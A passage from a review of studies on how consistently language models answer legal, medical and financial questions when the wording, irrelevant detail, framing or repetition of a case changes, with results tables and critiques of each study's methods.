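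A stricter measure also requires the new answer to be correct, f(τ(x)) = y_τ. Chen and colleagues report this as "statute correctness", which requires the model's whole set of statutes to match the new set exactly. GPT-5.2 on its own scored 74% on alignment and 69% on correctness. The gap between the two scores should be widest in tasks with many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that was right before a label-changing edit and then changes its answer must be right afterwards.

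A stricter score is the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. If only the edited version were scored, a model that told both patients in the sore-throat example to come in would get credit for being right about the one who cannot swallow water, even though it had not responded to the difference between them. A program that always gives the same answer scores zero on the stricter measure, because the two versions call for different answers. A program that picks at random from 20 statutes would get both versions right in one pair in 400.

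## Experiments that repeat or reword the same case

The simplest stability experiment leaves the case alone and asks the identical question again, which measures the noise floor.

### Identical questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) ran this experiment on 500 disputes, each from a US federal appeals decision in which the three judges split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

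The researchers asked each of three models from autumn 2024 every question 20 times. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the other settings as far as each company allowed. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

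They also tested o1, whose temperature users cannot set below 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%, ± 12 points).

A single dissenting answer in 20 makes a question unstable, so the share of unstable questions depends on how many times each one is asked. Suppose a model's answer favors the landlord on 95% of runs. Twenty runs will include at least one answer for the tenant about 64% of the time, but someone who asks twice will get conflicting answers only 9.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a disproportionate number of unstable questions on which nearly all the answers agreed. If GPT-4o had split ten to ten on every unstable question, two randomly chosen answers to the same question would have conflicted about 23% of the time across the full set. The real figure must be lower, but it is still high for a tool that many lawyers assume is deterministic.

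The difficulty of the cases explains little of this instability. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability were independent, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently on each run. In a free-speech case, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models concluded that it did on some runs but not on others.

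Instability on such questions is therefore not quite the same as error. The models agreed with the actual court between 46% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance, but a two-to-one decision is a weak standard for judging correctness. In practice, a client who receives one confident memo cannot tell that the next run might have favoured the other side. The experiment also provides little evidence about routine legal questions, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones.

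### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature 0 removes the random choice between words, but the probabilities of those words can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round at each step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A commercial server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. If two candidate words are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

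Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only list rounding order and differences between servers as possible causes, because the models they tested are proprietary. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite more direct evidence from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a 235-billion-parameter model and got 80 different outputs. The company identified varying batch sizes as the main cause and wrote replacement routines that give the same result regardless of batch size.

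Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured the same problem in three financial tasks: answering questions from the annual filings of three American banks, writing database queries, and drafting client summaries in a fixed format. They ran each condition 16 times. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature 0.

| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
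|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium (May 2025) | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, and that inconsistency in very large models is "an emergent property of model architecture". The evidence is too thin to support this. They tested only one model of 120 billion parameters, and the five models differ in maker and design as well as size. Of the two models with perfect scores, one ran on a local machine and the other, IBM's own Granite, ran on IBM's cloud. Engineers at Thinking Machines also made a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B reproducible by changing how the server does its calculations, which counts against the claim about architecture. And 16 identical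 outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

The percentages also measure how often the text is identical, so two answers that report the same revenue to the same customer count as different if one has an extra comma. That standard is sensible for an auditor who has to reproduce a document months later, which is the use the researchers had in mind, but it overstates the problem for a borrower, who cares whether the decision and the figures are the same. The two studies therefore measure different things, because a legal answer could change in every word without becoming unstable in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's sense.

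### Rewording a patient's message

After measuring how much answers vary without an edit, the tester changes the wording. The most thorough clinical experiment of this kind is the triage benchmark that Gourabathina and colleagues published in September 2026. It contains 1,954 cases from four sources: posts to a medical forum on Reddit, messages from cancer patients, short clinical scenarios used to test doctors' judgment, and exam questions. The edited versions bring the total to 6,232 scenarios.

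One edit swaps the patient's apparent gender, and another removes every sign of it. The "colourful" version adds a few intensifiers, and the "uncertain" version adds a few hedges. These two tone edits apply only to the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages, because exam questions aren't written in a patient's voice.

Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians, averaging 12 years' experience, gave 7,356 readings of 2,454 scenarios. Five models answered every scenario three times, and the team took each model's majority answer. The correct answer was the majority vote of the three physicians who had read the original version.

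| Reader | All originals | Reddit posts, original | Reddit posts, colourful | Change where physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 88.1% | 83.1% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 91.7% | 89.9% | 79.8% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B (September 2024) | 89.9% | 85.8% | 71.4% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) | 89.7% | 86.1% | 80.8% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (January 2025) | 78.1% | 73.2% | 61.2% | −14.2 points |
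| MedGemma-27B (2025) | 74.2% | 69.5% | 64.2% | −1.3 points |

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the physicians on the original cases but lost 10.1 points under the colourful tone, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. The last column averages all four edits and covers only the cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit.

Two of the team's examples show that small changes in wording can reverse a model's recommendations. In one, a patient describes stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch, and the edit made the patient sound less sure of the symptoms. A majority of the physicians saw no need for tests in either version. All five models agreed on the original but recommended tests after the edit. In the other, a cancer patient reports a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. The edit changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and had the patient ask whether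 this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted a visit and tests both times, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the edit.

The errors therefore go in both directions, though not equally often. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. A clinic that bought such a tool to reduce its workload might end up with more work.

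### How far the triage result can be trusted

The physicians also lost accuracy when the tone changed. On the Reddit posts, their accuracy fell by 5.0 points under the colourful tone, about half of GPT-4o's 10.1-point drop. Llama-3.3-70B and MedGemma-27B each fell by 5.3 points, barely more than the physicians. On this comparison, only three of the five models were clearly more sensitive to tone than the physicians.

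But the answer key exaggerates the physicians' loss. On the originals, each physician is scored against a majority vote that includes their own, which raises their accuracy. If all three answered by tossing a coin, they would match their own majority 75% of the time on average. They would score only 50% on the edited version, where the key comes from other physicians' votes. Physicians don't answer at random, so the effect is much smaller than 25 points, but some of their 5-point fall must come from it. The models' losses are unaffected because the models don't vote on the key.

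The restricted analysis in the last column has the opposite bias. It keeps only cases where the physicians' majority did not change, so the physicians can hardly do badly on them. Their gain of 0.8 points is therefore not a fair benchmark for the models. A fairer test would use one panel to choose the stable cases and a second to measure human performance on them.

The models' own drops in accuracy are better evidence, because nobody selected the cases by how the models behaved, and random variation alone would not be expected to lower accuracy only on the edited cases. GPT-4o's average loss of 3.6 points combines edits with large and small effects. Averaged over the three decisions, it lost about 5.4 points under each of the two tones, 2.1 when the edit removed gender and 1.4 when it swapped gender. On the decision about whether the patient should come in, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to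 86.6% under the uncertain tone.

The restriction removed between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the edit and the decision. That is a surprisingly large share for edits that should not matter, but part of it comes from having different physicians read each version. If every physician departed from the consensus on a random 10% of readings, two panels of three would disagree on about 5% of cases even if the text were identical, and on more if the departures clustered in borderline cases. The rest may come from edits that altered the case.

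The second possibility is worth considering because GPT-4o wrote the edits. One of the examples it worked from reads "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which few patients would write. A hedge can also convey clinical information, since "some difficulty swallowing" is arguably milder than "difficulty swallowing". But the physicians read the same odd sentences, and in that case their majority decision did not change.

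Low accuracy makes the models harder to rank. MedGemma-27B looks the steadiest in the last column, but it had the lowest accuracy of the five before any edit. DeepSeek-R1-32B was already below the majority-class baseline (84% to 86%, depending on the decision) before the edits, and was well below it afterwards.

MedGemma-27B was less accurate on visits for cases that originally described women, and the gap remained after the gender swap changed those patients to men. The gap seems to depend on the cases rather than the stated gender, so it is poor evidence of bias against female patients.

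All five models are also old for December 2026. GPT-4o came out two and a half years earlier, and the other four are models of 27 to 70 billion parameters that a hospital could run on its own computers. The study shows that a model can match physicians on tidy cases and still react to tone in ways that physicians don't. It doesn't measure how large the effect is in the models that patients use now.

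### The earlier study with medical students

*The MedPerturb Dataset*, by some of the same researchers, was the predecessor of this benchmark. It used the same three questions on 800 texts, but tested models from 2023 and 2024 and had 36 medical students in place of physicians. Its edits were cruder. For example, a small Llama model wrote the colourful version under instructions to add exclamations such as "wow" and "hey". The students looked steadier than the models under the gender and tone edits, at least on the mutual-information score.

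A third group of edits changed the format and had the opposite result. Two copies of GPT-4 played doctor and patient to turn a written case into a conversation, and GPT-4 then summarised the patient's replies. The students recommended self-care over 30% more often on the summaries than on the original cases, and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' overall recommendation rates hardly changed.

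This result does not show that the models did better than the students. The simulated doctor asked one question at a time and stopped when it was confident of a diagnosis, and the simulated patient answered only what the doctor asked, so any symptom that never came up was missing from the summary. If the summaries left out something important, the students were right to change their advice, and the models should have done the same. The team suggests this explanation and also the possibility that models are better than people at interpreting text written by models. The students also agreed with one another less when they read the summaries, so some of their changes were probably noise.

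### Typing errors and missing words

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The experiment added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease"), or deleted words. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about clinical notes. The models tested were a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model adapted to biomedical text. The main text gives no version numbers for the GPT and Llama models, so their age is unclear.

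Performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 results (56%). Those results come from only 72 conditions, each counted three or four times, once for each measure of performance. Across these conditions, scores held steady or improved in 15 of 24 with typing errors and 17 of 24 with sound-alike words, but in only 8 of 24 with deleted words. The model lost more than half its original score in four conditions, all of which involved deleted words.

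Deleting words doesn't reliably preserve the correct label. Once the name of the disease has gone from an abstract, no reader can be sure of recovering it, so a lower score may reflect the missing information rather than a weakness in the model. Hiding information can also raise the score. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had "digestive system disease" as its official category, but the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is also a reasonable answer. When the edit garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the official answer. Joshi treats this as a case in which noise removes a distraction, but the edit hid the most important fact in the text.

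Much of the apparent contradiction between these findings and the triage benchmark comes from the definition of "stable". Joshi calls a condition stable if the overall score fell by less than 5% of its original value. By that definition, GPT-4o would count as stable on the restricted triage cases, where its score fell 3.6 points from about 95%, and so would Llama-3.3-70B and MedGemma-27B. Gourabathina and colleagues present the same kind of loss as evidence of sensitivity. Joshi's figures also do not show how many individual answers changed.

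The tasks also differ. When some words in an abstract are misspelled, the rest of it still has plenty of clues to which of a few categories it belongs in, but a triage decision may depend on one phrase about how bad the pain is.

### Lay users' legal questions

Lawyers normally prepare the questions in legal benchmarks, putting the facts in order and removing whatever doesn't matter. People without lawyers have to do this themselves. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that existing benchmarks therefore measure the upper bound of a model's usefulness, while claims about access to justice depend on the lower bound. About three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer.

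In one study, researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, small models from 2024 and 2025, on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law-school exams. In one experiment, they put a typing error in every fourth, third or second word. In another, they added sentences about beautiful scenery, either in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question, or in pairs between its sentences and answer choices. They removed the line breaks so that the layout would not show where the question was.

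Accuracy generally declined in both experiments, though more typing errors did not always lower the score. The ranking of the three models also changed. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and rightly draw no firm conclusions from it. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a single score is up to about 10 points either way, so models of similar ability could easily change rank by chance.

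The errors are also much more frequent than in most people's typing. One published example asks for the statements that do "nt" apply, and misreading the "not" would reverse the task. The irrelevant scenery is a milder test, because no reader could mistake it for a legal fact. Lou and Shin expect irrelevant details from the user's own story to do more harm. Judges and court clerks complain mostly about important facts that people leave out or bury. A test of typing errors, the easiest fault to simulate, measures neither problem.

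### Different ways to ask what a word means

Lawyers can also change a model's answer by asking the question differently. American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words. In a dispute over whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping", the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that models train on so much everyday language that they can help predict how people use words.

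In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. They asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some added a "not". The team tried 15 models, mostly open models of modest size. Several had not been trained to follow instructions. The best known was GPT-4, from 2023.

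Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes in nine wordings, which gave 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. In 2,061 of them, the model answered "covered" to some wordings and "not covered" to others. This is a strict measure, since one differing answer in nine is enough to fail. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on all nine wordings in only five disputes, but on at least seven of the nine in 125 of the 138.

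The wordings also differ in difficulty. One asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that the person is not covered, which many people would have to read twice. The researchers acknowledge this, but they did not test the nine wordings on people, so nobody knows how consistent people's answers would have been. When they left out the four wordings whose answers most often differed from the rest, the models were unanimous in 33% of combinations.

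Unlike most rewording tests, this design gives a poor score to a model that always answers the same way. Some of the questions are reversed, so if a model always said "yes" and always picked option A, its replies would mean "covered" under five wordings and "not covered" under four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. It also answered "yes" to all 138 of the plainest questions, so it was probably giving much the same reply regardless of the dispute.

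Larger models' answers also changed with the wording. Llama-3.3-70B's share of "covered" judgments shifted by 46 percentage points when the question changed from whether it agreed that the person was covered to whether it agreed that the person was not. A lawyer could try several wordings and show the court only the wording that helped their case.

Even consistent answers would not justify the practice, because the answers are supposed to reflect how people understand the word. The study compared the models with earlier judgments from more than 1,300 American English speakers. GPT-4 did best on the plainest question, where it could predict the human majority in 83% of disputes using a cut-off fitted to the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. Newer models may be more consistent and agree with people more often, but the study concentrated on models with little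 training beyond the initial stage of learning from text, because Newsom's argument relies on that stage.

### Financial predictions and steadier prompts

In finance, *FinForesight* (November 2026) found that rewording changed 17% to 24% of predictions but barely moved the mean scores, so the gains and losses must have largely cancelled out. How much of the change is due to the wording depends on the noise floor, the share of predictions that change when the same prompt is simply repeated. Khatchadourian and Franco's results suggest that this share could vary a great deal between models.

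A hospital or bank controls the standing instructions it gives the model, though not how its customers write. Researchers have therefore tried to choose clinical prompts that are stable as well as accurate. A simple method scores each prompt by its accuracy minus λ times its flip rate under rewording. Suppose prompt A is 90% accurate with a flip rate of 15%, and prompt B is 88% accurate with a flip rate of 5%. With λ = 0.1, A scores higher, at 88.5 to 87.5. With λ = 0.5, B scores higher, at 85.5 to 82.5. Because λ sets how much accuracy the hospital will give up for consistency, choosing it takes clinical judgment and can't be left to the optimisation.

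The best prompt for one model may also be a poor choice for another. In the insurance disputes, GPT-4 tracked human judgment best with the plain yes-or-no question, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best with a multiple-choice version. A hospital that changes its model would therefore need to repeat the search. If the penalty is too heavy, the search will favour prompts that make the model recommend a visit to everyone, so the test set also needs edits that change the correct answer.

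Rewording experiments can show that wording changes a particular model's decisions, provided that the tester has measured how often those decisions change when the same text is repeated, and that experts would make the same decision on the original and reworded versions. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the experimenter chooses how strong the edits are. Joshi cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typing error, but the mildest typing condition in that study corrupts 10% of the characters. To estimate how many wrong decisions a measured loss of accuracy would cause, a clinic would have to know how its own patients write.

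## Experiments that add irrelevant detail or change the framing

Hospital, court and bank files usually contain many details that are irrelevant to the decision. Adding text to a case can show how such details affect a model, which rewording the case can't. Meaningless text makes the cleanest test, because nobody can argue that the model was right to take it into account.

### Meaningless words in front of a question

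Zhang, Koyejo and Yang published such a test in July 2026. They generated 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, filtered out real English words, and used the strings to build ten texts. Each text was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), or about 21,000 characters. The model received each text as a separate message before the question.

The questions came from four general benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam; GPQA, a graduate-level science test; Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult exam; and SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The team sampled 500 questions from each, except GPQA, which had 190 usable questions. They turned the models' reasoning off, or to its lowest setting if it could not be turned off. The table gives the GPQA results in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted from the last two columns.

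| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean change | INS | WTD (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

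GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but these averages conceal larger changes on individual questions. Its chance of answering a GPQA question correctly moved by 4.9 points on average, and it lost 12.2 points on its worst tenth of those questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth of GPQA. That tenth is only 19 questions, but the model lost nearly as much on the worst 50 questions of MMLU-Pro (47.3 points) and SimpleQA (51.6 points).

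Gains and losses did not always cancel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points overall on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 both scored about 57% on the clean GPQA questions, but their scores differed by more than nine points when gibberish was placed in front, so a buyer who compared them only on clean questions would have missed the difference.

The questions that changed differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. The overlap between two models' worst tenths of questions was 0.09 on the Jaccard index (shared questions divided by all questions in either set), compared with about 0.05 if each tenth were chosen at random. When the team split each model's runs in half, the per-question changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise does not explain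 the lack of correlation between models. The team calculates that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

Two models rarely lose accuracy on the same questions, so a clinic that changes its model can't reuse its list of fragile cases. Comparing two models' answers might catch some of these errors, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang did not test that.

Even ten tokens of gibberish, about the length of a short sentence, caused measurable instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tenth loss kept growing as the text lengthened from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The length of the text also affected which questions suffered. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing a model with a short note therefore reveals little about which cases it will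 get wrong when the added text is a whole file.

Real text had similar effects. The team also tried adding random tokens, web pages and a history of other exam questions with the model's answers. The exam history produced the highest INS, perhaps because it looked most like the task. Within one model, questions affected by one type of added text tended to be affected by the others, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

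Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced its INS and WTD and raised its clean accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its WTD further. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation slips that had caused most of its new errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

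The main results therefore describe models run with little or no reasoning, a setting a careful hospital would probably avoid for a diagnosis. None of the four benchmarks includes a triage decision, a verdict or a lending decision, so the percentages don't apply to those tasks. The experiment does show that text with no content can change individual answers without changing the average.

### Eye colour and hospitalization risk

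In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) generated 50 synthetic patient profiles with 15 features each, such as age, diagnosis, hours of sleep and a depression score. They then added up to 50 facts of little or no medical relevance, five at a time, including eye colour, recycling habits and whether the patient liked chocolate. Four models gave each version a hospitalization-risk score five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs.

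The outcome for each patient is the size of the change in the mean score from the 15-feature profile. For a given model and prompt, the team fitted

Δ = α₀ + α₁t + u + ε

where t is the number of batches added, u allows for differences between patients, and ε is the remaining noise. A positive α₁ means that scores drift further from the baseline as irrelevant facts accumulate.

Testing the slope α₁ is the right choice, because noise alone would make the level of Δ positive, as it does with INS. But the slope can rise either because the added facts shift the average score, which would bias a patient's result, or because they only make individual scores more scattered, which would make the result more random. The team found that scatter also increased.

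The abstract reports a significant increase across all models and prompts, but the detailed test results are weaker. GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, showed an effect under all four prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B showed an effect under three. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only 2026 model in the group, showed an effect under two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no effect under most of the prompts. Panda and colleagues also set a stricter significance threshold of about 0.004 to allow for multiple tests, and one of Claude's two results (p = 0.012) does not meet it.

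Some of the added facts may be relevant. Coffee affects sleep, which is among the 15 clinical features, and a charity donation gives some indication of income. The audit can't show whether race or sexual orientation moved the score, because both are among the 15 baseline features. It also measures risk scores rather than decisions. To learn whether mentioning a love of chocolate would lead to any patient being hospitalized, the team would need to choose a cut-off score and count how many patients crossed it.

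### When a low flip rate comes from a weak model

Patients also tell stories in which the relevant facts are hard to find. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) describes an audit, named AI-MASLD after a liver disease, that gave seven models 240 clinical cases, first as tidy text and then in a messier form. The cases formed six sets of 40, and each set tested one difficulty, such as redundant detail, emotional language, events out of order, or a patient who contradicts the laboratory results.

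On some test sets, the experiments measured how many initially correct judgments became wrong (flips). On others, they measured how well the model extracted the clinical facts, using an index that combines the share of facts found, the share of the output that was relevant, and brevity.

| Model | Flips, judging urgency | Flips, contradicting patient | Extraction index, redundant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
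| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.1% | 27.3% | 4.98 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1% | 15.0% | 4.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, quantized | 2.6% | 5.3% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 29.4% | 50.0% | 0.64 |

Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The quantized model had the lowest flip rate of the seven models on urgency and the second-lowest on contradictions, but its extraction index under redundant detail was about a fifth of GPT-5's. Shen and colleagues argue that the model's judgments were "absent, not stable". They compare its low flip rates to liver enzyme levels in advanced cirrhosis, which can return to normal because few cells remain to leak the enzymes.

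That claim is too strong. The model judged urgency correctly in 39 of the 40 tidy cases and kept 38 of those judgments in the messy versions, which would have been hard to do without taking in the relevant facts, unless nearly all the cases had the same answer. Its low index may also be due in large part to long or cluttered output. On the tidy cases, all seven models found between 92.5% and 95% of the facts, yet the index was already about 5.1 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for the quantized model.

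The study doesn't isolate the effect of quantization either. Shen and colleagues call Qwen3-Max the quantized model's full-precision counterpart, but they describe the quantized model as a version of Qwen3-32B, which they did not test at full precision. Their practical warning still holds, because a hospital that looked only at flip rates would have ranked the quantized model above GPT-5 and learned about the quantized model's poor summaries only after using it.

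Emotional language lowered GPT-5's extraction index by 39% but raised DeepSeek's by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. The index scores the facts a model reports, so a model could write a worse summary of a distressed patient's message and still make the same decision.

### Hardship stories and credit scores

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether added text changes a model's decision. In one of their nine scenarios, the model acts as a loan underwriter whose rules require a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant has 672. One version of the file adds a plea about hardship, and another adds neutral text of about the same length. The model should refuse both. In a third version, the score is 700 and the model should approve. The other scenarios cover emergency triage, with thresholds for blood oxygen and heart rate, and appeals against exam grades.

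The experiment tested eight models, from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 20 runs per version. Decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), though some of these differences will have been random variation. Of the 194 changes, 45.4% favoured the applicant who told the emotional story and 54.6% went against them. The approval rate differed between versions by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4.

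When a decisive fact changed, the models gave the right new decision in 82.2% of cases, so they weren't simply repeating the same decision whatever the input. The rate was 97% to 100% in the financial and medical scenarios where Chun and Elkins report the check. Most failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether some documentation was good enough.

The prompt helped the models by telling them to ignore inadmissible information and list what they ignored. Chun and Elkins tested such aids in separate experiments. In one, they dropped the instruction to ignore the story, and the approval rate differed by 1.0 point. In another, they deleted the rules against hardship stories and placed the story among the facts, and the rate differed by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They treat a difference of up to 3 points as negligible, but the interval extends well above 3,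 so the second experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. All these versions kept the numerical thresholds in the prompt.

The thousands of runs also come from only nine cases. More runs give a better estimate for those nine but little evidence about other cases. A later set of five immigration scenarios gave a small shift of 0.8 points towards approval, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points on those scenarios. There was no shift in an asylum case that included an account of torture but in which the filing deadline decided the outcome.

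In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stronger stories to push the models towards the wrong decision. The approval rate moved by only 0.6 points, which Chun and Elkins count as further evidence of robustness, but 43.2% of the paired decisions differed. An error in pairing the answers could produce that figure. About a third of the answers in a comparable experiment were approvals, and at that rate two answers from unrelated cases would differ about 45% of the time. If the pairing was correct, the stories reversed a great many decisions in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the approval rate. Results for each scenario would show which explanation is correct.

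### Frames that do change decisions

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a benchmark called FRAGILE. It contains 24,070 scenarios from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal duties. The model must choose between two options, with no threshold in the prompt to decide the matter. The team first recorded each model's choice and then reframed the case in one of three ways:

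- **Values:** the scenario emphasises a value that favours the other option, such as safety or free expression.
- **Timing:** the other option has effects "right now", and the model's first choice has them "in the long run".
- **Vividness:** the other option becomes a scene of immediate action.

They also reworded the cases without any frame, as a baseline. The table shows how often the model's majority choice over ten runs changed.

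| Frame | Llama-3.1-8B: framed / reworded | Mistral-7B: framed / reworded | Qwen2.5-7B: framed / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Timing | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

The headline flip rate of 28.6% is Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate, and the average across the three models was 27.6%. Plain rewording accounts for much of that. Value frames roughly doubled the flip rate seen with plain rewording, timing frames added 7 to 18 percentage points, and vivid wording added nothing. On the Supreme Court cases, value frames changed 40% to 49% of choices, compared with 19% to 25% for plain rewording.

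In triage, the timing frames changed between 55% and 79% of choices, but they also changed a material fact. When two patients compete for help, it matters whether the help works now or in several months, so a model that switched to the option with immediate effects may have been reasoning well. The language model that checked the edits would not have caught this flaw, because it was instructed to treat shifts in timing as framing, not as changes of fact.

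The conference abstract *FRAGILE* concludes that framing governs the decisions, citing as evidence that the flips "consistently follow the framing's intended direction". The design guarantees this result, because every frame pushes against the model's first choice and there are only two options. Any change, even one caused by chance, therefore goes in the intended direction. The comparison with plain rewording is better evidence of framing's effect.

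*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) reports a cleaner test of framing. An 80% chance of success is the same fact as a 20% chance of not succeeding, so a change of advice between them can't be a response to new information. The team wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and consumer rights, each at four probabilities, and asked seven models whether the person should go ahead, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as the possible answers.

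The model's advice differed between the chance-of-success and chance-of-failure wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). It reversed between "yes" and "no" in 42 comparisons (0.63%), and the other 98.1% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 comparisons the model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of the changes, so a patient who hears about the risk of failure would tend to get more discouraging advice than one who hears about the chance of success.

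All seven models showed the effect. GPT-4o mini changed its advice most often, in 63.3% of comparisons, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To measure how much advice varies even when the wording stays the same, Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran three of the models repeatedly on 32 scenarios. Two runs of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for two different wordings.

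Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the noise floor. Telling the model to look past the framing reduced them only to 22.8%. A bank or clinic could add the missing probability automatically, although consistent advice may still be bad. For example, Hwang and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the model's internal calculations, reduced flips for all three models, but under the value frames it also lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on the conflicts of duty by 18.8 points.

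### Why the studies disagree

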